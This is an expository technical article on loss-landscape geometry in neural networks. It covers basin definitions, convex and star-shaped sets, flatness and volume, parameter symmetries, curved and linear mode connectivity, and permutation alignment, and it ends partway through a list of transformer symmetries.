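# The geometry of loss basins and what convex and star-shaped assumptions get wrong

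## Loss, low-loss regions and the shapes a set can have

The loss landscape of a neural network is its error on the training data, pictured as a height above each possible setting of its parameters. Training moves the network downhill to low ground, which researchers usually call a basin. Basins play a large part in attempts to explain why neural networks do well on data outside their training set. Researchers measure how flat a basin is, how much of the landscape it takes up and how simple the network inside it must be. Nearly every such measurement relies on an assumption about the basin's shape.

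### Parameters, loss and generalization

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The output depends on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit (a neuron) affects another. A network with N parameters corresponds to a point in N-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each parameter. Even a small image classifier in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) has 269,722 parameters, so each setting of its parameters is a point with 269,722 coordinates.

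The loss assigns a height to each point. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as an average over n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output for the i-th example, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the output and the correct answer. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly computes the slope of L at the current point and takes a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.

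The test loss is the same average taken over examples not used in training. A network generalizes if it also does well on those examples, which low training loss does not guarantee. Huang and colleagues trained their neural network on 50,000 small images and compared it with a linear model of similar size. Both labeled every training image correctly, but the neural network labeled 92% of new images correctly and the linear model only 49%.

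### Three things called a basin

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) remarks that researchers often use the word "basin" loosely. The word refers to at least three different sets.

A **low-loss region** is the set of all parameter settings whose loss is below a freely chosen threshold. *Model Merging* (2026) uses the mathematical term, sublevel set. The region grows as the threshold rises.

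A **basin of attraction** is the set of starting points from which descent ends at a given minimum. It depends on the training method as well as the loss, and most of its points can have high loss. Researchers have to run the training to map one. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) does this for very small networks by training from many starting points and recording where each run ends.

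A **behavioral neighborhood** is the set of parameter settings around a trained network, the anchor, whose outputs stay close to the anchor's. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures this closeness without using the correct answers, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

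A toy network shows how much these sets can differ. It has two weights, u and v, multiplies its input by both, and is trained to return the input unchanged. With squared error and 1 as the only training example, the loss is (uv − 1)². It is zero wherever uv = 1, along a curve through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) and its mirror image where both weights are negative. At a threshold of 0.01, the low-loss region is two thin curved strips, one along each branch.

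The basin of attraction of the point (1, 1) is instead a straight half-line. Descent in very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so only starting points with u = v and both weights positive lead to (1, 1). The half-line contains (10, 10), where the loss is 9,801, but not (2, 0.5), where the loss is zero.

Adding a third weight, w, to the toy model separates the behavioral neighborhood as well. This weight multiplies a second input, and the result is added to the output. If the second input is zero in the training example, the training loss does not depend on w, and the low-loss region extends without limit in that direction. On data where the second input is not zero, changing w changes the output, so a behavioral neighborhood measured on such data is narrow in the same direction.

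Confusing these sets can undermine an argument. Huang and colleagues define a basin as the points near a minimum with loss below 0.1, because they can compute the volume of that set. They then reason about the chance that a search lands in the "attraction basin" of a good minimum, which is a different set with a different volume. They acknowledge the gap and list how to identify attraction basins correctly among their open questions. Scherlis and Belrose explicitly distinguish the two. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses another definition, the range of weight changes over which a language model still succeeds at its tasks. Inside that range the model's wording often changes while its final answers stay correct, so this criterion is looser than requiring similar outputs.

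Picturing a basin as a hollow with a rim all round can also mislead. Huang and Deng consider wide connected valleys a more accurate description of the landscapes of very large networks. Isolated minima do exist, however. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues describe landscapes whose minima and saddle points may be isolated or joined in flat regions.

### Convex, star-shaped and connected sets

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a solid disc. A set is star-shaped, or a star domain, if it has at least one point, called a star point, that can be joined to every other point by a straight segment inside the set. A room is star-shaped if there is somewhere to stand from which the whole room is visible. Here, a set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it, however much the path bends.

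A convex set is star-shaped because every point in it is a star point. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2024) relates the two definitions in this way. A star-shaped set is connected because any two of its points can be joined by two straight segments that meet at the star point.

The reverse implications fail, as two plane figures show. A plus-shaped cross is star-shaped, because the segment from its center to any other point stays inside it. It is not convex, because the segment from the tip of the upper arm to the tip of the right arm leaves the cross. A ring is connected but has no star point, because from any point in it, some segments to the far side cross the hole.

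Whether a set is star-shaped depends on the viewpoint. For example, a cross made of two bars, each 6 units long and 2 wide, has a total area of 20, all of it visible from the center. From the middle of the right-hand end, the visible part is the whole horizontal bar, with area 12, and a triangle of area 1 in each of the two vertical arms, for a total of 14, or 70% of the cross. The part of a set visible from a point is always star-shaped around that point, whatever the shape of the full set.

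Many volume estimates count only the part of the low-loss region that is visible from the anchor, the network at which the estimate is centered. Scherlis and Belrose define a network's local volume as the size of the largest star-shaped region around it where a chosen measure, such as the loss or the KL divergence, stays below a threshold. Any trained network can serve as the anchor, and it need not be a star point of the low-loss region.

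In the toy network, the low-loss strip has no star point. The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), but at their midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), it is about 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.01. Such a rise along a straight segment is called a loss barrier. From any other point in the strip, a segment to a point far enough along the curve also leaves the strip. Whether a region is star-shaped can also depend on the threshold. If the threshold is raised to 1, the two strips meet at the origin, and the combined region is star-shaped from the origin and from no other point.

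Basins of attraction need not be star-shaped either. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proves this for a ring of coupled oscillators, a physical model with many resting states. Almost every straight line out of a resting state leaves its basin and re-enters it infinitely often, and nearly all of the basin's volume lies in tentacles far from the resting state. The theorem is about oscillators whose state space wraps around on itself, so it does not carry over directly to neural networks, but it does show that a simple system can have basins of this kind.

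Some researchers define a basin partly by its shape. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* defines a basin as a convex set where the loss is nearly constant, with higher loss just outside it. It requires convexity because curved low-loss paths join almost any two trained networks, so a definition that required only connectedness would put nearly all of them in one basin.

### Curvature and flatness

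A network sits in a flat place if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss, and in a sharp place if they raise it a lot. The usual way to put a number on this is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which gives the curvature in every direction. Near a minimum θ₀ the slope is zero, and for a small displacement d

L(θ₀ + d) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ dᵀH d

where H is the Hessian at θ₀. The formula is in current use: Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, apply it to the late phase of language-model training, and assume that the curvature is positive in every direction.

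The Hessian has N perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the curvature in that direction. A step of length t from the minimum along an eigenvector raises the loss by ½λt², so if the threshold is ε above the minimum, the region extends a distance of √(2ε/λ) in that direction. These distances are the half-widths of an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the curvature of another, the ellipsoid is a hundred times as wide along it.

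The Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, as Huang and Deng report. Where an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite width, and the region's true extent depends on terms the formula leaves out.

### Volume in many dimensions

If one region is twice as wide as another in every direction, it has twice the length on a line, four times the area in a plane and eight times the volume in ordinary space. In N dimensions the factor is 2^N, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025). For the classifier with 269,722 parameters, this factor has more than 81,000 digits. Widening the region by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by a number with more than 1,100 digits.

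Differences in width too small to see on a plot therefore become enormous differences in volume. For the same reason, almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just under its surface. In 269,722 dimensions, the inner ball with 99% of the radius holds less than one part in 10^1177 of the volume.

Researchers therefore compare the logarithms of volumes. The log-volume of an ellipsoid is the sum of the logarithms of its widths plus a constant that depends only on N. Doubling one width adds log 2, and doubling all of them adds N log 2. Two regions whose log-volumes differ by a small percentage may differ in volume by thousands of orders of magnitude.

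Some regions have infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and found that several pixels were never used in the images on which they compared outputs, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without effect. To get finite sizes, they weight each point of parameter space by the probability that the network's random starting weights would fall there. A region's size is then the chance of hitting it at random, which is at most 1. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance of hitting its behavioral neighborhood at roughly 1 in 10^360,000,000.

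### Symmetries that leave the function unchanged

Many points in parameter space describe the same network function. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the coordinates but not the outputs. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Weights can also be rescaled in networks whose neurons use the common ReLU rule, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes how multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged. The same rescaling works between whole neighboring layers, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list similar symmetries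 for the attention heads of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

The neuron-swapping symmetry makes separate copies of a minimum, while the rescaling symmetry stretches a single minimum into a continuous curve or surface. The toy network's curve uv = 1 comes from rescaling, and the strip around it has infinite area. Every point on the curve gives the same function, but the curvature across the strip is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Measured by the Hessian, one of these two identical networks is therefore about fifty times sharper than the other. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that we should instead study a reduced space in which all equivalent settings count as one point. Most practical measurements still use the raw parameters.

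### Why the shape matters

Calculations of flatness, volume and complexity all assume a shape for the low-loss region. Hessian-based flatness treats the region as an ellipsoid centered on the anchor. The common volume estimators measure the distance from the anchor, along random straight lines, at which the loss or another function used in its place first crosses the threshold. They therefore count only the points that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without leaving the region. Fan and colleagues point out that this always underestimates the true volume.

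The error then affects estimates of complexity. Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of local volume as a measure of how much information a network contains, since a network that is harder to hit at random takes more information to specify. Volume also matters directly in the volume hypothesis, the idea that training finds networks that generalize because they fill more of the low-loss part of parameter space. If the low-loss region were the cross described above, a network at the end of an arm would have a smaller local volume than one at the center and would count as more complex, although both belong to the same region.

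## Curved low-loss paths between trained networks

Before 2018, researchers usually pictured each trained network at the bottom of its own valley. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, give two reasons for this picture: the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and the loss is high on the straight line between two trained networks. They and a second group independently found curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stays close to its value at the two ends. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a well-trained setting of the parameters.

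In 2016, Ballard and colleagues found high barriers between the minima of a network with three hidden neurons, and the barriers disappeared when they added neurons. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, the second group, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), mention this early hint of low-loss paths.

### Training a bend point

Garipov and colleagues train two networks from different random starting weights and then freeze both, at w₁ and w₂. They add a third setting of the parameters, the bend point θ, and join it to each endpoint by a straight segment. A number t between 0 and 1 gives the position along the path:

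φ(t) = 2[tθ + (0.5 − t)w₁] for t up to 0.5

φ(t) = 2[(t − 0.5)w₂ + (1 − t)θ] for t from 0.5 to 1

The bend point starts midway between the endpoints, so the path begins as a straight line. At each training step they draw a random t, compute the loss of the network at φ(t) on some training examples, and move θ a little way downhill. Nothing else changes. Over many steps this minimizes the average loss along the path:

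ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt

They also train a smooth version, the Bézier curve φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, which bends toward θ without passing through it. Training a path usually takes less than 50% more time per pass through the data than training a single network.

The table gives their results for several image classifiers. MNIST contains handwritten digits, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights.

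| Network and dataset | Loss at the worse endpoint | Highest loss on the straight line | Highest loss on the Bézier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

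For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the worst network on the straight line mislabels 90% of test images, which is no better than guessing. No network on the curve mislabels more than 7.01%, the error rate of the worse endpoint. The curve is only 1.55 times as long as the line.

High accuracy along a path is much weaker evidence than low loss. In a ReLU network without batch normalization (a step that rescales each layer's signals), shrinking all the weights toward zero and adjusting the constants added in each layer to match leaves every predicted label unchanged until the weights reach zero. Any two such networks are therefore joined by a path through the origin that is accurate everywhere except at the origin, but the training loss rises a great deal along it. The trained curves avoid this rise and pass through networks that compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions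 of 50 networks on one path and got 21.03% of test labels wrong, against 22.0% when they combined only the two endpoints.

The method can also join networks trained with different batch sizes, optimizers and learning-rate schedules, as Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues showed in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018).

### Relaxing a chain of points

Draxler and colleagues look for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. Their algorithm, AutoNEB, comes from molecular physics. It starts with a chain of networks, called pivots, spaced evenly along the straight line between the endpoints. For each pivot, it computes the downhill direction and discards the part that points along the chain, which would make the pivots slide toward the two ends and leave the highest stretch of the path unmeasured. The remaining part moves the pivot sideways, toward lower loss. After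 each step, the algorithm spaces the pivots evenly again.

A chain can have low loss at every pivot but high loss between them. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) relaxed such chains in a network with 136 weights and found much higher loss between neighboring pivots, because the valleys curved sharply. AutoNEB therefore measures the loss at nine places between each pair of neighboring pivots and adds a pivot where the loss rises too far. Draxler and colleagues ran 14 rounds of relaxing the chain and adding pivots.

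"Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape" joined ten trained networks for each architecture. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the minima and 0.032 at the highest points of the paths. For the deeper of the two DenseNets, a type of network with many connections between layers, it rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026. These rises are tiny compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3. On CIFAR-100 the rises were larger, and the loss of ResNet-56 went from 0.043 to 0.298. That is still small beside the untrained loss of 4.6, but the path would leave a low-loss region defined by a threshold of 0.1, so the claim of "essentially no barriers" depends on the scale of loss considered.

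The published paths are also the best of many attempts. AutoNEB can get stuck on a path with needlessly high loss, and Draxler and colleagues then look for a detour through other networks. If one path joins network A to B and another joins B to C, the two together join A to C, and the highest loss on the combined path is the higher of the two paths' peaks. A chain of low-loss paths can therefore replace a direct path with higher loss.

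### How spare neurons open a path

The toy network with loss (uv − 1)² gives the same output at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but no low-loss path joins the two points, because every path between them crosses u = 0, where the loss is 1.

Adding a second hidden neuron, with weights u₂ and v₂, changes the loss to (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 1)². If u₁ = v₁ = cos s and u₂ = v₂ = sin s, the loss is zero for every s, because cos² s + sin² s = 1. As s runs from 0 to π, the first neuron's weights go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), while the second neuron's weights leave zero and return to it. The extra neuron therefore allows a curved path of zero loss between the two networks, but the straight line between them still passes through the origin, where the loss is 1.

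Draxler and colleagues describe a similar maneuver for a network that computes exclusive-or, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With only two hidden neurons, A and B, their roles cannot be exchanged gradually without getting some case wrong along the way. A third neuron, C, makes the exchange possible. C first replaces B, so B's incoming weights can change while its outgoing weight is zero. B then takes A's role, A takes B's former role from C, and C is no longer needed. The example doesn't prove that this happens in large networks, but it is consistent with their finding that barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper.

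### From paths to simplexes

A low-loss region can extend in many directions that a one-dimensional path does not cover. Garipov and colleagues trained two paths between the same VGG-16 endpoints, starting both bend points from the same place. The bend points ended 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 between the endpoints, so at least two quite different paths existed.

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, looked for simplexes with low loss throughout. A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions, and its corners determine it completely. They kept the trained networks fixed as corners and added connecting corners one at a time. They trained each new corner by minimizing the average loss at five random points in the simplex, minus a small multiple of the logarithm of its volume. The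 volume term keeps the simplex from collapsing.

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they joined two trained networks through a growing set of shared corners. The volume of the resulting shape peaked at about 10⁵ and fell to about 10⁻⁴ at the eleventh connecting corner, so they conclude that the low-loss set has at least 10 dimensions. As a check, they sampled 25 networks from each shape, and every one labeled more than 98% of the training images correctly. In another experiment, they linked seven trained networks with 12 simplexes. Fort and Jastrzebski had earlier pictured the landscape as a set of low-dimensional wedges that may be connected.

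Ten dimensions is a lower bound because it is only the most the search could find, and it is tiny compared with the millions of parameters in such a network. Each simplex is convex only because Benton and colleagues chose a convex shape to fit inside the low-loss region. The region itself can have any shape.

### Newer searches

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, question how reliable the 2018 methods are. They report a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script that limited the method to networks near each other. They also ran AutoNEB four times with its original code and settings, and the highest training loss on each path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

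The earlier result still holds for nearby endpoints, where the curves went around high barriers on the straight line between them. Because of the bug, though, it no longer supports the claim that a single bend is enough to connect networks trained entirely separately. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) provides some evidence for that claim. It describes a Bézier curve, with no rise in loss, between two randomly initialized networks trained to solve a physics problem.

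In 2025, Tian and colleagues developed their own method, which moves from one network to the other through the full parameter space. It moves the weights a small step toward the target, bringing in the layers in stages. Averaging unrelated weights reduces their spread, so the method rescales each layer to its original spread. It then trains the network until the loss is low again, rescales once more and takes the next step. One ResNet18 path took 35,000 steps.

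Low-loss paths joined 200 pairs of LeNet5 networks on MNIST, and 40 pairs of ResNet18 networks and 10 pairs of compact transformers on CIFAR-10. The training loss stayed below 0.1 on all these paths, although the test loss rose along the ResNet18 ones. Stricter settings kept the training loss at or below 0.006 on a ResNet18 path. The search for a path stops very near the target network rather than exactly on it, and starting from sharp minima could make it fail.

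Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the walk to a diffusion model, which generates images, and to NanoCLIP, which matches images with text. They joined one pair of trained networks of each type. The training loss along the NanoCLIP path never exceeded 0.09, while it reached 6.69 along an AutoNEB path. They tested 20 points between each pair of successive steps on the NanoCLIP path, and the highest loss increased by less than 5.3%.

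Zhang, Kim and colleagues (May 2026) studied paths between language models in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*. They trained small GPT-2 models with either AdamW, the standard optimizer, or Muon, a newer one that tends to spread a weight matrix's strength more evenly over its directions. Before connecting two models, they aligned them by rewriting one model's weights without changing the function it computes. On five text datasets, straight lines between aligned models trained with the same optimizer still had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 in loss on held-out text. Paths with one trained bend lowered the barriers to 0.01 to 0.06.

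A bent path also joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. The held-out loss was 3.51 at one end and 3.48 at the other, and at most 3.55 at the reported points in between. Along the path, the weight matrices changed smoothly from the pattern typical of AdamW to the one typical of Muon.

### What a path establishes about the region

A path whose loss stays below a threshold proves that its two ends lie in the same connected part of the low-loss region, provided that the path has been checked closely enough. It does not prove that the ends share a basin of attraction or that the region is convex. The table above contains direct evidence against convexity, because the endpoints have low loss and the straight lines between them do not.

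A low-loss path with one bend comes closer to the star-shaped case, because straight low-loss segments connect the bend point to both endpoints. But each pair of networks gets its own bend point, whereas a star-shaped region requires a single point connected to every network in this way.

A low-loss path can also be narrow. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured the curvature along AutoNEB paths between image classifiers. The loss stayed low, but the curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints. Where the curvature is four times as high, the low-loss region is about half as wide at the same loss threshold. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them while holding them close to it. SGD noise drove the networks back toward the flatter ends, in some cases even when the loss increased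 slightly in that direction.

Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that many low-loss paths exist and that their methods favor some over others. Every trained path has this limitation, because an optimizer chose it for its low loss. Optimizers can find arbitrary patterns in such a large space. In *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks*, Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) used a similar procedure to fit shapes they chose into the loss surface, including, as Benton and colleagues note, a cow. Finding a low-loss curve is evidence that one exists, but not much evidence about typical directions.

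Finding low-loss paths between some pairs of networks does not establish that the whole low-loss region is connected. Draxler and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that the region is a single connected piece, and Tian and colleagues concluded in a 2025 version of their work that it is "fully connected". In their 2026 paper, Tian and colleagues say they do not directly address what the region looks like. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports ten successful path searches between networks trained on addition modulo 97, but offers connectedness only as a conjecture.

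Finding a path between every tested pair of networks does not prove that the low-loss region is connected, because the tests can miss a small separate piece. Suppose such a piece caught 5% of training runs. Two random runs would land in the same piece with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so ten pairs would all be connectable 37% of the time, and 40 pairs 2% of the time. If the separate piece caught only 1% of runs, even 200 pairs would all be connectable about 2% of the time. Pieces that ordinary training never reaches would not show up. A failed search does not prove that two networks are disconnected either, since AutoNEB failed on NanoCLIP where another method succeeded.

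Only a proof can show that a whole low-loss region is connected. Skorokhodov and Burtsev cite a 2019 proof by Nguyen that, under assumptions they call very mild, the low-loss region is connected at every loss threshold. Zhang and colleagues rely on Nguyen's work only for wide networks. They prove that if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough, the zero-loss solutions within the weight-size limit associated with AdamW form a connected set, as do those within the limit associated with Muon. The width their proof requires for Muon can grow as a power of the number of training examples, far beyond practical sizes.

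Trained networks with only two hidden neurons can have no low-loss path between them. A dataset can be constructed for which the AdamW and Muon solutions provably lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss set, and every path between them reaches a loss of at least ½.

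## Loss barriers on straight lines and the part symmetry plays

Curved low-loss paths join many pairs of trained networks, but they cannot show that a region is convex or star-shaped. Both definitions involve straight segments, so testing for either shape requires measuring the loss along straight lines. The result depends heavily on symmetry, because two networks that compute the same function can have a high loss barrier between them if their neurons are in a different order.

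### The barrier formula

Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of two trained networks. Each number λ from 0 to 1 gives a point on the segment between them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

The loss barrier is the highest loss on the segment minus the average loss of the two ends:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)], with the maximum over all λ from 0 to 1

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses this form for networks with nearly equal losses. Other researchers subtract the weighted average (1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B) at each point before taking the maximum. The two versions agree when the ends have equal loss. If the loss rises linearly from 0.1 at one end to 0.3 at the other, the first version gives a barrier of 0.1 and the second gives zero. If two networks both have losses below a threshold and the second version gives a barrier of zero, the loss is below that threshold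 along the whole segment.

The barrier is about 2.5 for the two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 in the earlier table of curved paths. Researchers estimate barriers by sampling the segment at 10 to 30 points, and many use the test loss or error rate instead of the training loss.

Barriers arise because averaging two networks' weights does not, in general, average their outputs. The usual losses are convex in a network's outputs, so averaging the outputs of two networks never gives a loss above the average of their losses. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bound the rise at λ. If the loss changes by at most K when the outputs move by one unit, the rise is at most K times the root-mean-square distance between the outputs of the network θ(λ) and the weighted average of the two networks' outputs.

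### A barrier from swapping two neurons

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how large this difference can be:

f(x) = a₁ relu(w₁x) + a₂ relu(w₂x)

Let the first neuron have (w, a) = (1, 1) and the second (−1, −1). Only the first neuron is active for positive x, and only the second for negative x. In both cases the active neuron returns x, so the network computes f(x) = x.

Swapping the neurons gives the first one weights (−1, −1) and the second one weights (1, 1) without changing the function. But halfway between the two settings, all four weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the only training example is x = 1 with correct answer 1, the squared error is zero at both ends and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

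At other points on the segment the network computes (1 − 2λ)²x. The squared error at x = 1 passes a threshold of 0.01 less than 3% of the way along the segment and reaches 0.13 at λ = 0.1. Undoing the swap removes the barrier because the two settings then coincide.

The same argument works for networks of any size. A convex set contains the average of any of its points. If a convex low-loss region contained a network and all its reorderings, it would also contain their average, in which all the neurons in a hidden layer have the same weights. Such a network can do no more than one with a single neuron in each hidden layer. The low-loss region of raw parameter space therefore cannot be convex for any task that needs a wider network.

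### Networks that share their early training

Symmetry causes less trouble when two networks start as copies of the same network. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random image alterations. They measured the error rate at 30 points on the straight line between the copies. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the two copies' average error.

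When the copies were split at the very start of training (k = 0), only a small MNIST network passed the test. For all the larger image classifiers, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had identical starting weights. ResNet-20 copies became linearly connected if they shared the first 3% of training, and VGG-16 copies if they shared the first 1.5%. Copies of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, had to share the first 20% and 16%, respectively.

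Copies split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore trained the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for a full-length run after the split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those measured before.

The ImageNet percentages refer to test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split tested. Since the low-loss region depends on the training loss, these results are weaker evidence about its shape than the test percentages suggest.

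Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that the loss falls steadily along the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) identified several training choices that systematically break this pattern. It also found that where the pattern holds, it holds even on lines that reach the solution from unrelated starting points. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) found examples for and against the usual interpretations of plots of the loss along such lines, and recommended caution in drawing conclusions from them.

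*No Wrong Turns* (Guille-Escuret, Naganuma et al., 2023) found that, along the training path, the downhill direction almost always has a positive component toward the final weights. The component is small. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to the final weights was mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02, an angle of about 89 degrees. Some agreement is inevitable because the training steps produce the final weights. Most of the line from the starting weights to the final weights lies at high loss, so it provides little information about the shape of the low-loss region at its end.

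### Reordering neurons before drawing the line

Nothing forces networks trained from different starting weights to have their neurons in the same order. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) conjectured that this is the main reason for the barriers between such networks, and that most networks SGD finds would have no barriers between them if their neurons were put in a suitable order. They call the conjecture bold and report that extensive attempts to refute it failed. As indirect evidence, they found that barriers between a network and its own reordered copies have a similar distribution to barriers between independently trained networks.

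Testing the conjecture directly requires finding the right order for the neurons. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 possible orders, so nobody can try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three search methods. The most widely used, weight matching, reorders network B to bring its weights as close as possible to network A's. For each layer, it scores how similar the incoming and outgoing weights are for every pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, and then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Changing one layer alters the scores in its neighbors, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly until nothing changes. It takes seconds to minutes and uses no data. It does not always find the best order, because finding it is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers.

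With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues found the first straight line without a barrier between two independently trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10, but the networks were very wide. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that reordering lowers the barrier enough only when ResNet-20 is 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 four times. Since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, the wider ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the normal one. On ImageNet, reordering ResNet-50 lowered the barrier but did not remove it. *C²M³* (2024) reports that weight matching reduced the barriers for ResNets on CIFAR-100 from between 7.00 and 8.37 to between 1.04 and 1.54, measured on training and test images.

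Part of the remaining barrier arises because averaging weakens the neurons' responses. When two paired neurons respond similarly but not identically, their differences partly cancel, so the averaged neuron varies less from one input to another. If their responses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the average has three quarters of that variance. *REPAIR* (2022) found that the variance shrinks further with each layer, until neurons deep in the averaged network barely respond to the input. It rescales the neurons' responses to correct this. Rescaling improves averaged networks but also moves them off the straight segment, so a low loss after the repair is evidence for a slightly bent path.

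*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the conjecture. Under the weaker version, any two networks have some reordering that connects them, which can differ from pair to pair. Under the stronger version, each network has a single order that connects it to all the others at once. Only the stronger version would make the landscape convex for these networks after reordering, and Sharma and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence supports only the weaker one.

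As a first step toward the stronger reading, they reordered two networks to match a third and measured the barrier between the first two. The barrier fell, and the drop was larger in wider networks. They conjecture that the stronger reading holds for wide enough networks. In another experiment, a reordering that aligned two fully trained networks also aligned them at each earlier stage of training.

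As originally stated, the conjecture covers only networks that SGD finds. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss networks that have a barrier on the straight line between them however their units are reordered. They conclude that low barriers result from the training method and not from the architecture alone.

### The richer symmetries of transformers

Reordering neurons does little for transformers, which have many other ways to change their weights without changing their function. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort these into four classes, each containing the one before:

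- **Permutations** reorder the neurons in a feed-forward layer, or the heads in an attention layer.
- **Semi-permutations** can also split one unit into several weaker copies that add up to the original.
- **Orthogonal transformations** rotate or reflect the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The normalization step depends only on the length of this list, so a rotation has no effect on the output as long as every layer that reads or writes the stream rotates its weights to match.
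- **Invertible transformations** apply inside attention heads. A head multiplies its query weights by its key weights, so multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by the corresponding inverse leaves the product unchanged.

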